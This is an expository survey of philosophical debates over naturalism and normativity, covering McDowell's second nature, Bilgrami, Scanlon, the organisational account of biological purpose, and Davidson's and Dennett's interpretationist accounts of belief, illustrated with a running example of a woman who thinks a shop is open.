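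### Where the 2010 contributors locate norms

*Naturalism and Normativity* contains several accounts of what norms are. Bilgrami and T. M. Scanlon think that values or reasons are there for people to respond to, while Price explains norms as features of human practice. Paul Redding, drawing on Robert Brandom and Bernard Williams, argues that we can't understand our present norms without understanding the earlier ones they grew out of. Erin Kelly and Lionel McPherson object to the usual kind of moral naturalism because it turns questions of justification into questions of explanation. Explaining why people condemn cruelty does not show that they are right to condemn it. Peter Menzies asks how reasons are related to causes.

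The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews regrets that the book has more to offer on kinds of naturalism than on kinds of normativity. The editors open with Putnam's remark that "normativity is ubiquitous", and the reviewer points out that it could be ubiquitous and still take different forms. This gap is serious because a philosopher who can explain what makes a belief false may still be unable to explain what makes one unreasonable.

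### Putnam and Dupré on plural descriptions

Hilary Putnam trusted physics for much the same reason as Alex Rosenberg, and his version of the reasoning is known as the "no-miracles argument". The success of physics is good evidence that physics is true, but much weaker evidence that nothing else is true. Putnam denied that physicists can describe everything, and De Caro quotes him as saying that this is "not because there are regions in which physics is false" but because the world has many levels of form.

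Putnam's favourite example was a chair, which we can describe in the language of carpentry, furniture design, geometry or etiquette. Each description is correct and useful, and none reduces to another. Etiquette is the most relevant to beliefs because it is normative. If the chair at the head of the table is for the guest of honour, other people should not sit in it, and no measurement of the chair will show this. A scientific naturalist can reply that this is a fact about what the people at the table expect, which a psychologist could study. Putnam would then need a case where a norm holds whatever people expect. The belief about the shop may be one, since it would have been false even if everyone on the street had shared it.

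Putnam also argued that one reality can have several equivalent descriptions. He cited a physics paper in which some descriptions of a quantum system contain bosons and others contain fermions, the two basic classes of particle. According to Putnam, physicists attribute this difference to their choice of representation, although the system itself is real. This is a problem for Rosenberg, who holds that the world is made of fermions and bosons. But the example is weak evidence that beliefs are irreducible, because both descriptions come from physics.

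Dupré rejects the assumption that science is unified. He argues that every form of scientific naturalism relies on a "myth of monism", the belief that there is one kind of reality and one authoritative way of knowing about it. In his 2010 chapter on the study of human nature, he argues that commitment to a single authoritative perspective hinders inquiry. De Caro agrees and adds that pluralism is now widely accepted even within the natural sciences, though he allows that monism can sometimes be a useful rule of method.

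Even if Dupré is right about the sciences, we need a further argument to show that there are norms. Chemistry, biology and economics might all be irreducible to physics in a world where nobody had a reason to do anything. But pluralism does weaken one argument against the existence of reasons, which is that everything real must fit into a single scientific picture.

Putnam and Dupré also disagree about supervenience. Putnam wrote that he could not see how any naturalist could deny that human psychological states supervene globally on the physical universe. He was answering Stephen White, who held that an agent's perspective and the objective perspective are too different for the question of supervenience to apply. Dupré objects that supervenience has no empirical content. Nobody will ever find a second world physically identical to ours and check what its inhabitants believe. De Caro replies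 that this counts against supervenience only if every belief has to rest on empirical facts, a requirement he thinks is too strict.

### Rorty and McGinn on doing without explanation

Richard Rorty's chapter is called "Naturalism and Quietism". A *quietist* thinks philosophers should drop certain questions rather than answer them. Rorty wanted to give up Sellars's metaphor of two images and the hope of combining them into one picture. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought we need at most a "synoptic narrative" of how human practices came to be as they are, and that philosophers should talk to historians and anthropologists about it. He saw no use in tracing human achievements back to the movements of particles, and held that no kind of thing is more fundamental than any other.

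On this approach, we would explain the woman's mistake by describing how people came to keep shops, post notices and blame each other for ignoring them. But a history of how people came to blame each other does not show that the blame is fair. And if two historians tell different stories, we need some way to choose between them. The reviewer replies on Rorty's behalf that people already have plenty of standards for judging such stories and use them every day. That seems true, but those standards are themselves norms. Rorty would say that they need no deeper foundation, while his critics will feel that he still has to explain them.

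Marie McGinn (not Colin McGinn) finds a distinctive kind of naturalism in Ludwig Wittgenstein. She reads him as more interested in describing how people live and respond to meaning than in explaining meaning. One reason is that, as Wittgenstein remarked, we already have to use language "full-blown" when we give explanations, so a theorist who sets out to explain meaning relies on meaningful words from the start.

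This shows that we have to use meaningful language to explain meaning, but it doesn't show that we can't explain it. The explanation is circular only if it relies on meaning to do the explaining. Fred Dretske, for example, wrote in English when he defined information in terms of probability, but his definition did not mention what any word means. McGinn's preference for description is more persuasive as advice, because philosophers who start with a theory may not notice how many different things people do when they say that someone believes something.

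### The editors disagree

In their 2010 introduction, De Caro and Macarthur placed liberal naturalism between scientific naturalism and supernaturalism. In a recent paper, Macarthur calls this "middle" position a misunderstanding, because it suggests that liberal naturalists practise a "mild" metaphysics, with a list of what exists that is longer than a reductionist's and shorter than a theist's. He argues that liberal naturalism is scepticism about all metaphysics, including scientific naturalism and supernaturalism. He thinks metaphysicians belittle or deny the "appearances", by which he means Sellars's manifest image. In his view, liberal naturalists should recover that image, and with it the self to whom the world appears.

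De Caro's position looks very much like the mild metaphysics that Macarthur rejects. De Caro is a realist about irreducible entities and wants a general account of how they depend on physical ones. But Macarthur's complaint that metaphysicians deny the appearances does not fit De Caro well, because he insists that consciousness, intentionality and morality are real as they stand.

De Caro and Macarthur are closer than Macarthur's language suggests. Both accept that the woman had a belief and a reason to doubt it, and neither thinks this needs scientific confirmation. They disagree about whether there is a further question of how her belief relates to the physical world. De Caro thinks there is, and that supervenience is at least part of the answer.

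Macarthur's approach spares him from having to defend a theory of levels or explain why supervenience holds, but it makes ghosts harder to exclude. De Caro has an imperfect rule for excluding them. Macarthur rejects supernaturalism on the grounds that it is metaphysics and that metaphysics denies appearances. Yet to someone who believes that her prayers are answered, God's help may be part of how the world appears. Macarthur would need some way of telling which appearances to trust, and it is not obvious that he can find one without saying something about what exists.

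### Are beliefs extra items?

For De Caro, a complete list of what exists would include beliefs. A list of the physical facts alone would leave out the woman's belief, even though her belief supervenes on those facts and so is not a second object in her head alongside her neurons.

Putnam thought philosophers had wasted their time trying to make a general inventory of the universe. According to De Caro, he allowed a more modest kind of ontology, in which we ask what our best theories and practices commit us to. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and criticise them for believing things without good reason, so our practices commit us to the existence of beliefs, but we don't have to put beliefs and the particles of physics on a single list.

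He also held that some judgments, such as those in ethics and mathematics, are objective without describing any object. When we say that someone is good, the person exists, but there is no separate thing called goodness. One could treat the woman's case the same way. She and the notice exist, and "she should have known better" may be objectively true even though no "should" exists alongside them. This makes irreducible norms much less strange, but it doesn't explain what makes the judgment true. In mathematics we can point to a proof, while people who disagree about whether she was careless may have nothing so decisive.

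Macarthur thinks it is a mistake to make the inventory at all. He argues that everyday psychology is not an early attempt at science. If he is right, the Churchlands' comparison between beliefs and demons fails, because people did not introduce beliefs as a hypothesis to explain behaviour, and so there is no such hypothesis for a better theory of the brain to refute. To understand other people, he says, we need an "aesthetics of understanding others" rather than science or metaphysics. The phrase suggests that getting to know a person is more like coming to appreciate a work of art than testing a theory.

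The difficulty is that we also use beliefs to make predictions. Anyone who knew that the woman wanted bread and that she thought the shop was open could have predicted that she would walk to the corner. The Churchlands can say that prediction is what a theory is for, and that a theory can turn out to be false. Macarthur can answer that prediction does not always require a theory. For example, old friends often know what will make each other laugh, though few could state a theory of humour.

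## Reasons and values as part of nature: McDowell, Bilgrami and Scanlon

John McDowell, Akeel Bilgrami and T. M. Scanlon all think that the holiday notice gave the woman a reason to doubt that the shop was open, whether or not she took it in. None of them thinks that natural scientists could discover this reason, or that it belongs to a second, immaterial world. But McDowell starts by asking how an animal can respond to reasons at all, Bilgrami by asking what the world must contain if people are to act in it, and Scanlon by asking what settles whether a claim about reasons is true.

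### How McDowell makes room for reasons

When the woman pulls the handle and the door doesn't move, she concludes that it is locked. Her experience seems to justify this belief, and McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) starts from the difficulty of saying how. Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, presents this as a choice between two unattractive views. On the first view, the experience is simply an effect of the door on her nerves. But McDowell thinks that only something with content can count for or against a belief, and a disturbance in the nerves has no content. It would explain her belief, and perhaps excuse it, but not justify it. On the second, which McDowell attributes to Donald Davidson, only a belief can justify another belief. The door then causes her to believe things but gives her no reason to, and McDowell doubts that such beliefs would be about the door at all.

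McDowell's way out is to say that experience already has content. The woman feels *that the door won't open*, which is something she can also judge to be so. But feeling a door resist is an event in the life of an animal, so McDowell has to show that a natural event can justify a belief. He gave a short version of his argument in a 1999 lecture at Münster, which Willaschek (2000), in *Reason and Nature*, published with papers by critics and McDowell's replies. It goes roughly like this:

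1. Natural scientists make events intelligible by, for example, bringing them under laws. McDowell calls what they describe in this way the *realm of law*.
2. We make people intelligible differently, by considering what speaks for and against the things they think and do. This is Sellars's space of reasons.
3. The second kind of understanding does not reduce to the first, so we won't find reasons in the realm of law.
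4. That would put reasons outside nature only if the realm of law were the whole of nature.
5. But people learn a language and grow up among others who give and ask for reasons, and so become able to respond to reasons themselves. This ability is their *second nature*, and acquiring it is a normal part of growing up.
6. Responding to reasons is therefore natural, even though it has no place in the realm of law.

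McDowell accepts modern science. *Naturalism—Week 11*, a course handout, quotes his chapter in *Naturalism in Question*, where he calls a clear conception of the realm of law "a modern achievement". Medieval Aristotelians already thought of knowing as a natural power, but they had not clearly separated the two kinds of understanding. McDowell thinks that modern philosophers separated them and then wrongly assumed that only one applies to nature. Max Weber used "disenchantment" to mean the modern conviction that there are no mysterious forces and that people can in principle control everything by calculation. Spiegel (2022), in *Liberal Naturalism with(out) Reenchantment*, recommends restoring norms to this picture without magic or miracles. McDowell's proposal is similar, since he finds meaning in human lives but not in the movement of the planets.

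A reductionist will reject step 3. In his review of *Mind and World* for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor complained that an unwary reader might think someone had shown reduction to be impossible. McDowell later conceded, in his replies at Münster, that subsumption under laws is a poor description even of how we understand animals, and that the naturalism he had attacked was perhaps "no better than a straw man". He still thought that reasons were special, even on a more realistic account of scientific explanation, but he did not argue for this at length.

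Wright, who is critical of McDowell elsewhere, gives a better argument for step 3. Even if neuroscientists found the brain states that are the woman's experience of the door and her belief that it is locked, they would not be describing either state as representing anything. On that description, it is hard to see why the first state should count in favour of the second. Teleosemanticists would answer that their own descriptions do include content, which they explain in terms of biological functions. In the passages that *Naturalism—Week 11* quotes, McDowell objects that Ruth Millikan assigns rationality to a system made up of the head and the world around it. That system doesn't sleep or walk, but the woman who thinks about the shop also walks there.

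### The rational wolf

Another naturalist strategy is to base reasons on what a species needs. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is in some way defective. Philippa Foot and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle hoped to show that human beings who break promises or cheat are defective in a similar way. McDowell responded in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires reason.

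Such a wolf can think about doing things that do not come naturally to wolves, such as hanging back while the others bring down the deer and then taking his share. If someone tells him that wolves need to hunt together, he can agree and ask why *he* should. The general truth doesn't settle the matter, because truths of this kind allow exceptions. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it doesn't follow that any particular person does. Telling him that his instincts favour hunting doesn't help either, since he can now ask whether to follow them.

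The story does not show that the wolf has no reason to hunt. McDowell thinks that people who have had a decent upbringing can see why they should do their share by thinking about fairness and friendship rather than zoology. Biology can no longer settle the question by itself, but it still matters in two ways. It limits what an upbringing can make of someone, and facts about what people need are among the things they should consider.

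Someone who learned that natural selection had given her too high a view of her social standing would be in the wolf's position. She could still ask whether to keep that view.

### Bilgrami on intending and predicting

In *The Wider Significance of Naturalism*, his chapter in the 2010 collection, Bilgrami also concludes that values are there to be responded to, but he starts from action. He takes up a point philosophers sometimes credit to Spinoza, that nobody can at the same time intend to do something and predict that she will do it. Suppose the woman predicts from her past visits to the shop that she will probably come home with cake. She is looking at herself as a neighbour might, as someone with certain tendencies. When she asks what she ought to buy and settles on bread, she is making up her mind. She can switch between the observer's standpoint and the agent's, but she can't take both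 at once.

Bilgrami's point holds if predicting means forecasting from evidence, but people also tell others what will happen when they announce their intentions. If the woman says "I'll be at the shop at nine," a friend can plan to meet her there. As Elizabeth Anscombe stressed, though, the woman would support this statement with her reasons for going and not with evidence about her habits.

He then argues that we can take the same two standpoints on the world. A chemist can treat a loaf as something to observe, and a hungry person can respond to it as something worth having. On Bilgrami's view, the world can move us to act, and not just to study it, only if it contains values as well as the facts that scientists describe. When we perceive these values, they make demands on us. He therefore rejects both the view of Hume's followers that values are projections of our desires and Kant's view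 that we cannot perceive them. He adds that intentional properties are plausibly a special case of value properties. If so, his conclusion also covers beliefs and intentions.

Humeans will say that he goes too far, because an agent needs only desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. The woman wants bread, thinks the shop has some, and goes. She is taking the agent's standpoint, but this explanation involves no value outside her.

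Bilgrami raises this objection himself and answers it with an observation by Gareth Evans. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window, not into her own mind. Bilgrami thinks desire is usually similar. If you ask her whether she wants bread, she considers whether bread would be a good thing to have. This suggests that when we desire things, we see them as desirable. If she had to inspect her mind to find out what she wanted, she would be back in the position of an observer.

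This is a good point about how people know what they want, but it doesn't establish that values exist apart from desires. If you ask someone whether she finds a joke funny, she will think about the joke rather than examine her mind. But it doesn't follow that the joke would be funny if nobody were ever disposed to laugh. A Humean can say that thinking about the bread is simply how we let our desires respond to it.

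Bilgrami could borrow a reply from McDowell, who compares values with colours. We can't explain what red is without mentioning how red things look, but tomatoes really are red, and someone who calls them blue is mistaken. Values might likewise be real properties of things even though we can't understand them apart from our responses. McDowell said at Münster that he meant the comparison only to remove one objection to moral truth, and that it did not prove there was any. The comparison would also remove an objection to Bilgrami's view, but it wouldn't establish his conclusion that values must be in the world, because it shows only that they could be.

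Both sides also have difficulty with a smoker who wants a cigarette but sees nothing good in having one. Her case shows that not every desire presents its object as desirable. Bilgrami allows for exceptions, and this is presumably one. But Humeans also have to explain how she can want something without valuing it. They usually answer that her values are her more settled desires, or her desires about which desires to have. That may be right, but they then have to explain why the settled desires should have more authority than the craving.

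### Scanlon on the domain of reasons

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), the fullest statement of his approach, Scanlon treats being a reason as a basic relation among four things: a fact, a person, that person's circumstances, and something the person might do or think. In the woman's case, the fact is that the notice announced a holiday, her circumstances include having read it, and the response is to doubt that the shop is open. Scanlon does not think anyone can define this relation in non-normative terms. His approach requires neither a theory of upbringing nor a special kind of perception.

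Scanlon divides our claims into domains, such as mathematics, natural science and practical reasoning, and holds that each domain has its own standards for determining which claims are true. To find out whether there is a prime number between 20 and 25, we calculate, and we don't need physics to confirm that numbers exist. Similarly, to find out whether the notice was a reason for doubt, we think as carefully as we can about what counts as evidence for what. If the best such thinking supports the claim, there is no further question about whether reasons are among the things that exist in the universe.

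Domains are not completely independent. People who believed in witches thought that witches caused illness, and claims about the causes of illness have to meet scientific standards. The claim that witches cause illness fails to meet them, so there are no witches. A claim that one thing counts in favour of another is not by itself a claim about what causes what, so Scanlon thinks it doesn't conflict with science.

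Scanlon can also partly answer Simon Blackburn's question of why supervenience holds. "The notice gave her a reason for doubt" is partly a claim about a piece of paper in a window. Scanlon separates this from the purely normative claim that *if* someone has read such a notice, and has no evidence against it, she has a reason for doubt. If the pure claim holds in all circumstances, reasons will vary only when the ordinary facts vary. Blackburn could then ask why the pure claim holds, and Scanlon would reply that we can only give more reasons for accepting it.

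The usual worry about this view is that it is too easy. Someone could invent a domain of "schmeasons", with strict standards of its own and no claims about causes. By those standards, she might have a schmeason to believe whatever rhymes. The idea of a domain doesn't explain why we should care about reasons and not schmeasons. Scanlon can reply that asking what we should care about is already asking what we have reason to care about, so the answer is trivial. This is correct, but a believer in schmeasons could make the same reply using her own word.

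McDowell agrees with Scanlon that we can't check our views about reasons from outside, and he likes Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their ship while afloat in it. But McDowell pays more attention to the people who hold these views, because he thinks we can't understand what reasons are without also understanding the capacities people acquire through upbringing. For Scanlon, truths about reasons don't depend on any account of how people come to grasp them. He needs to show only that these truths don't conflict with what scientists tell us about nature, not that they are part of nature.

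### Is second nature explained or only named?

Since McDowell wants to show that reasons belong to nature, his argument depends heavily on what second nature is. He contrasts his view with what he calls *rampant platonism*, on which reasons form a structure independent of anything human, and people happen to have a mysterious ability to detect it. His own view is supposed to be less mysterious because we acquire the ability to recognize reasons through an ordinary upbringing.

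Wright points out that a rampant platonist could accept nearly everything McDowell says about upbringing. The platonist can agree that what is right depends partly on human needs, that an ordinary education is enough to awaken the special ability, and that well-educated people can find out what is right. McDowell might be making the stronger claim that different moral principles would hold if human life were different. But he wants to say the same about logic as about ethics, and it is hard to believe that the principles of logic would change if people had different needs. Wright concludes that McDowell has "simply not explained" how the appeal to second nature is meant to help.

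Gubeljic, Link, Müller and Osburg, four participants at Münster, raised a related objection. McDowell had written that second nature has a "foothold in the realm of law" because it develops from potentialities that every normal human infant has. If those potentialities belong to the realm of law, a law-governed process must somehow turn into one that no law captures. If they don't, the infant already has something that scientists cannot describe. The four concluded that there is a gap either way, and called the supposed foothold "a slippery surface".

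McDowell replied in Willaschek's collection that he regretted the "foothold" remark. He said he had never needed a detailed story connecting upbringing with natural law. He needed only to show that there is nothing spooky about responding to reasons, and for that it was enough to notice that children normally come to do it, much as they normally go through puberty. He also granted that second nature is not unique to rational beings, since rolling over on command is second nature to a trained dog.

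McDowell's comparison with puberty is less reassuring than he suggests. We are confident that puberty is natural partly because biologists can explain it by hormones. If all children normally began to talk with angels at the age of five, that would be part of growing up, but it would still be supernatural. And if dogs have a second nature too, having one can't be what makes someone responsive to reasons. It also doesn't make anyone right about reasons, as McDowell accepts, since vices can be second nature as well as virtues.

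Elsewhere in the same replies McDowell gives Wright a better answer. A rampant platonist thinks that reasons come first and that we are lucky enough to be able to detect them. Someone who thinks that reasons are projections of the human mind puts our capacities first. McDowell says that neither comes first, because we can't understand either without the other. A rampant platonist cannot accept this, so it does distinguish McDowell's view from rampant platonism. But it is still a claim about what we can understand, and it leaves open how an infant who responds to no reasons becomes an adult who does. Forman's *Autonomy as Second Nature* (2008) describes McDowell as offering no theory of this, only Aristotle's account of how character forms, as a model that should reassure us. McDowell would probably accept the description, because he compares his kind of philosophy to therapy, but readers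 who aren't reassured still have no explanation.

### Infants, animals and pain

McDowell's account of experience also has difficulty with babies and animals. If the woman's experience of the door draws on her concepts, then a baby or a dog, which has no concepts in McDowell's demanding sense, can't have an experience like hers. He accepts that both are sensitive to their surroundings, but Wright notes that the same reasoning applies to pain. A baby with colic doesn't have the concept of pain, yet it seems absurd to deny that the baby feels what an adult would feel.

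In *Mind and World* McDowell answers that people and animals both perceive, but that people do so in a special form. On his view, reason changes the whole of human perception rather than adding to an animal layer that we share with dogs. This allows him to say that dogs feel pain and fear, but not that their pain and ours have an ingredient in common. Wright found this part of the book wholly unpersuasive.

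Wright suggests a simpler view. The woman's experience might be such that anyone with the right concepts has to take it as showing a stuck door. A toddler who pulled the handle could have the same experience but, lacking those concepts, be unable to use it as a reason. McDowell already says something similar about facts, which anyone suitably equipped can grasp but which do not depend on anyone's grasping them. On Wright's proposal, experience can still justify beliefs, and babies can still be in pain. It is not obvious what McDowell would lose by accepting it.

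### Goals in self-maintaining organisms

Some philosophers think McDowell made the gap between humans and other animals too wide by describing animals as little more than mechanisms. They draw on Schelling and Hegel, who thought that living things already have purposes and that the human mind develops from them. On this approach, agency comes in degrees, so a bacterium has a little and a dog has more. Language transforms this earlier agency but can't be reduced to it.

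They need an account of purpose that doesn't just read human aims into bacteria. Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, argues that recent theoretical biology can provide one. He starts from Hans Jonas's objection to cybernetics, the science of self-controlling systems that Norbert Wiener helped to found in the 1940s. Its founders hoped to explain purpose in terms of feedback. Jonas imagined a man steering a torpedo towards a ship, then replaced him with a device that corrects the course automatically. The man had a purpose, but Jonas denied that the device or the torpedo had acquired it, because a torpedo needs nothing. (Whether some other machine could have needs is a separate question.) Living things are different because they must keep taking in food and energy to stay alive. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". He thought we recognise it only because we are alive ourselves,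 and that no scientist could explain it.

Sachs thinks that Jonas was right about torpedoes and wrong about science. He relies on the *organisational approach* of Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others, who say that a living system meets two conditions:

- It is open to its surroundings, from which it takes energy and materials and to which it returns heat and waste.
- It is closed in its organisation. Its parts act as constraints, which means that they channel what happens inside it, as a cell's membrane does. Each constraint depends on at least one of the others and helps to maintain at least one.

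A burning candle meets the first condition and comes close to the second, since its heat melts the wax that feeds the flame. But the flame does nothing to secure the conditions it depends on, whereas a cell maintains its membrane, finds sources of energy and gets rid of poisons. The cell's activity helps to produce the conditions it needs to continue. Defenders of the approach think this is what having a purpose is in the simplest case, and that the purpose is the organism's continued existence.

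Unlike teleosemantics, this account depends on how the organism works now, not on its ancestors. Swampman, the chance duplicate of Davidson, would have goals as soon as he began to breathe and digest. Sachs adds that natural selection can't be the source of purpose, since organisms must already be keeping themselves going before selection can favour some over others. Millikan could reply that she wanted to explain the functions of particular traits, not what it is to be alive.

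Biologists can study all of this, but they can't study second nature. Sachs concedes in a note, however, that the approach may only identify the kind of circular causation that underlies purpose, without explaining how purpose arises from things that have none. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes two tests for any such account. It should locate agency among the causes of what happens and show that we can't explain organisms without agency. The organisational approach seems to do better on the first test than on the second, because a sceptic can describe the membrane, the energy and the waste without mentioning a goal.

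If it passes both, then things can go well or badly for a frog in a sense that doesn't apply to a heart. A fly, unlike a speck of dirt, is good for the frog. That gives Bilgrami at least a modest kind of value in the world, though it depends on the frog's needs. Reasons may also have developed from this kind of value, both in evolution and in each child.

But the frog that snaps at dirt has only failed to get food, and no one would call it unreasonable. The rational wolf is an organism too, and he can ask why he should do what keeps him alive. Usually he will find good reasons. A parent who gives her child the last of the food has a reason to do so, even though her own survival counts against it, and she won't discover that reason by studying how her cells maintain themselves.

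## Beliefs as what interpretation finds: Davidson and Dennett

When a woman sets out with a shopping bag, her neighbour can tell that she wants bread and thinks the shop is open. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett explain what beliefs are by asking how people can tell such things. As interpretationists, they think she has the belief if ascribing it makes the best sense of what she does, so the belief is not a hidden object the neighbour has to guess at. An interpreter can't leave out reasons, because making sense of people includes seeing why they do things.

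### Interpreting from scratch

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker while knowing nothing about her language or beliefs, a task he called *radical interpretation*. The idea comes from W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the difficulty as one of too many unknowns. What people are willing to say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. The interpreter could work out either of these from the other, but at the start she knows neither.

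She can still make progress, roughly as follows:

1. She finds out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. People can often tell that someone is sincerely asserting something without knowing what it is.
2. She assumes that the speaker's beliefs fit together logically. If he accepts "A ka B" only when he also accepts A and B separately, "ka" probably means "and".
3. She assumes that he is mostly right about things in plain view.
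4. She pairs his sentences with conditions in the world. For example, "Gavagai!" is true when he says it if and only if he can see a rabbit.
5. She checks these pairings against what he says and does next, and adjusts both the meanings and the beliefs until everything fits reasonably well.

The assumptions in steps 2 and 3 make up the *principle of charity*. Despite the name, Davidson considered them necessary for interpretation, not a kindness to the speaker. Without them, the interpreter could give any sentence any meaning by supposing that the speaker had strange enough beliefs.

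Suppose the interpreter doesn't know the woman's language. On the holiday she hears the woman say "Ovra bel" on her way to the shop, which the interpreter can see is shut. There are at least two ways to understand this:

- The sentence means that the shop is shut, and the woman rightly believes that it is.
- The sentence means that the shop is open, and the woman wrongly believes that it is.

If this remark were the only evidence, the first reading would be more charitable. But the woman pulls the handle, stares at the door and says "Ovra tun". Over the next few weeks, she and her neighbours say "Ovra bel" when customers are going in and "Ovra tun" late at night. The first reading makes the whole street wrong about the shop almost every day, while the second makes one woman wrong once, on a day when the shop was unexpectedly shut. The interpreter should choose the second reading, even though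 it makes the original remark false. Charity applies to the whole pattern of what people say and do, which is how an interpreter can discover mistakes.

Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky objected that neither linguists nor children learn languages in this way. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) replies that he never said they did. He wanted to know what makes people's thoughts and words intelligible to others, and he thought this question would remain even if everyone were born speaking English.

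### Anomalous monism

Davidson also argued that mental events are physical events, even though no one can reduce psychology to physics. He called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" here means "not governed by strict laws". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

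1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. The woman's decision makes her legs move, and the locked door changes her mind.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. A strict law mentions everything that could prevent the effect.
3. There are no strict laws that predict or explain events described in mental terms.
4. So the strict law that covers her decision and the movement of her legs must describe the decision in some other way.
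5. Only physics offers any prospect of a complete system of strict laws, so the other description must be physical.
6. Her decision is therefore a physical event, and so is every other mental event that has physical causes or effects.

Step 4 relies on the idea that one event causes another however we describe them. If a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day destroyed the bridge. But no law of physics mentions newsworthiness. Davidson thought that "decision" is similar, in that it picks out a physical event by a description that physicists have no use for. (Critics reply that an event's being a decision then has no causal power.)

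Earlier philosophers who identified the mind with the brain had expected scientists to discover laws linking each kind of mental state to a kind of brain state. Davidson denied that there are such laws, and this was part of his argument that mental events are physical. On his view, the woman's decision is a particular physical event, but there need be no physical feature that all decisions to buy bread share. He could therefore answer Elisabeth's question about how a soul can move a body by saying that the decision is already a physical event.

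The second premise is less secure than it looks. Davidson defended it by arguing that we count something as a real change only when we can describe it in terms that appear in laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws with exceptions would meet this condition. If causes don't need strict laws, Davidson hasn't shown that the woman's decision is a physical event. His account of belief could still hold, because, as Stueber (2019) notes in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, someone can accept interpretationism without accepting any particular theory of causation.

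### Rooks and pieces of wood

Davidson accepted that there are rough generalisations about beliefs. For example, people who want bread and think the shop is open usually go to the shop, other things being equal. His third premise is that nobody could ever replace "other things being equal" with a complete list of conditions.

Davidson's main reason is that rationality helps to determine which beliefs a person has. *The Normativity of Intentionality*, by Yoo, discusses one of his examples. If we are sure someone believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we shouldn't interpret her next remark as meaning that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. Davidson's point is that beliefs are the beliefs they are largely because of their logical relations to one another, not just that people seldom contradict themselves, though that may be true. Yoo admits that we can also assess clocks and hearts as good or bad.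 But to find out what someone believes, an interpreter has to use her own standards of reasoning and find that the other person mostly meets them, whereas a cardiologist doesn't have to apply those standards to a heart.

Henry Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, explains the premise by comparing beliefs with chess pieces. Even if every rook anyone had ever seen was a small wooden tower, and every small wooden tower was a rook, this correlation wouldn't be a law. A piece is a rook because of how it moves in the game, whatever its material or shape, so people could start using the towers as knights tomorrow.

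Jackman then imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that describes anyone's brain states in as much detail as we like. So far, everyone in a certain brain state has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. Then the device detects this state in someone who could not reasonably hold that belief, given her other beliefs. According to Davidson, we should say she has the brain state but not the belief, so the correlation between the two was never a law.

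But Jackman doesn't think this works, because people believe unreasonable things all the time. If we set a high standard of rationality, on which people accept all the consequences of their beliefs and never contradict themselves, someone can fall short of it and still have beliefs. A physical system might also have to meet the standard if we set it so low that anyone with a mind meets it. The philosopher Brian Loar proposed fifteen simple constraints of this kind. One is that anyone who believes "not (p or q)" believes neither p nor q. Loar thought that relations among brain states could match these constraints, much as a calculator's states match the rules of addition. Davidson needs a standard that people always meet but that is too demanding for a physical theory to capture, and Jackman argues that there isn't one.

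This is a serious objection, but Davidson has a possible reply. Whether interpreters can accept that the woman has an odd belief about rhubarb depends on what else she believes, what she has read and how tired she is. They don't seem to apply either a perfect standard or a fixed minimum, and there may be no way to list in advance which lapses are acceptable. If so, Loar's fifteen constraints leave out most of what interpreters rely on. But Davidson's premise is that strict laws of this kind are impossible, so he also has to rule out every longer list, which is hard to do.

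### Davidson's chapter in *Naturalism in Question*

In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?", his contribution to De Caro and Macarthur's first collection, Davidson adds a second reason why mental concepts don't reduce to physical ones. He compares them to the concept of sunburn. Two patches of skin could be exactly alike even if only one is sunburnt, because only one was burned by the sun. Similarly, what someone's thoughts are about depends partly on how she acquired them, so two people could be in relevantly similar physical states while only one is thinking about our moon.

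He also describes a more exact version of radical interpretation, which he calls the Unified Theory. The interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences a person would rather have true. She doesn't need to know what the sentences mean, because she can use a result from Richard Jeffrey's theory of decisions. Take any sentence *s*, and let T be a sentence that is bound to be true, such as "Either the shop is open or it isn't." In Jeffrey's theory, the value a person places on T is an average:

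value(T) = P(*s*) × value(*s*) + P(not *s*) × value(not *s*)

Here P is how likely the person thinks something is. An average can't be higher or lower than both numbers that go into it, so a rational person can't prefer both *s* and its negation to T. From patterns like this, the interpreter can work out which of the speaker's words means "not", and then which means "and".

The equation also connects preferences with beliefs. If the woman values an open shop at 10, a closed shop at 0 and T at 8, she must think the shop has an 80% chance of being open. In practice, the interpreter would have to infer such numbers from many preferences. She could then see which sentences become more probable to the woman when a rabbit runs past or the baker raises the blind, and begin to work out what they mean. Davidson admits that nobody understands people this way. He wants to show that an interpreter could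 in principle recover beliefs, desires and meanings from simple preferences, provided the person is rational.

Davidson thinks two of the usual doubts about whether this theory is scientific are weak. The first is that the theory is holistic, because it assigns beliefs only in relation to other beliefs. But we also measure weights and temperatures by relating things to one another. The second is that the theory mentions causes outside the person, but biologists and volcanologists also use concepts that refer to outside causes.

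Norms make more of a difference. A physicist who fits a curve to some points applies her standards of reasoning to something that doesn't reason. An interpreter uses her own standards to understand someone else's reasoning, and records what the other person thinks in sentences of her own. She can't check those standards independently by asking other people, because she would have to use the same standards to understand their answers. Davidson said he neither knew nor much cared whether this meant the theory didn't deserve to be called a science. That seems sensible, and it suits liberal naturalism. He could accept formal theories and experiments in psychology while denying that anyone will ever translate the results into physics.

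### Dennett and the chess program

Dennett puts more weight on prediction. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as it is supposed to, as we do when setting an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what something ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act rationally. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as a system whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way.

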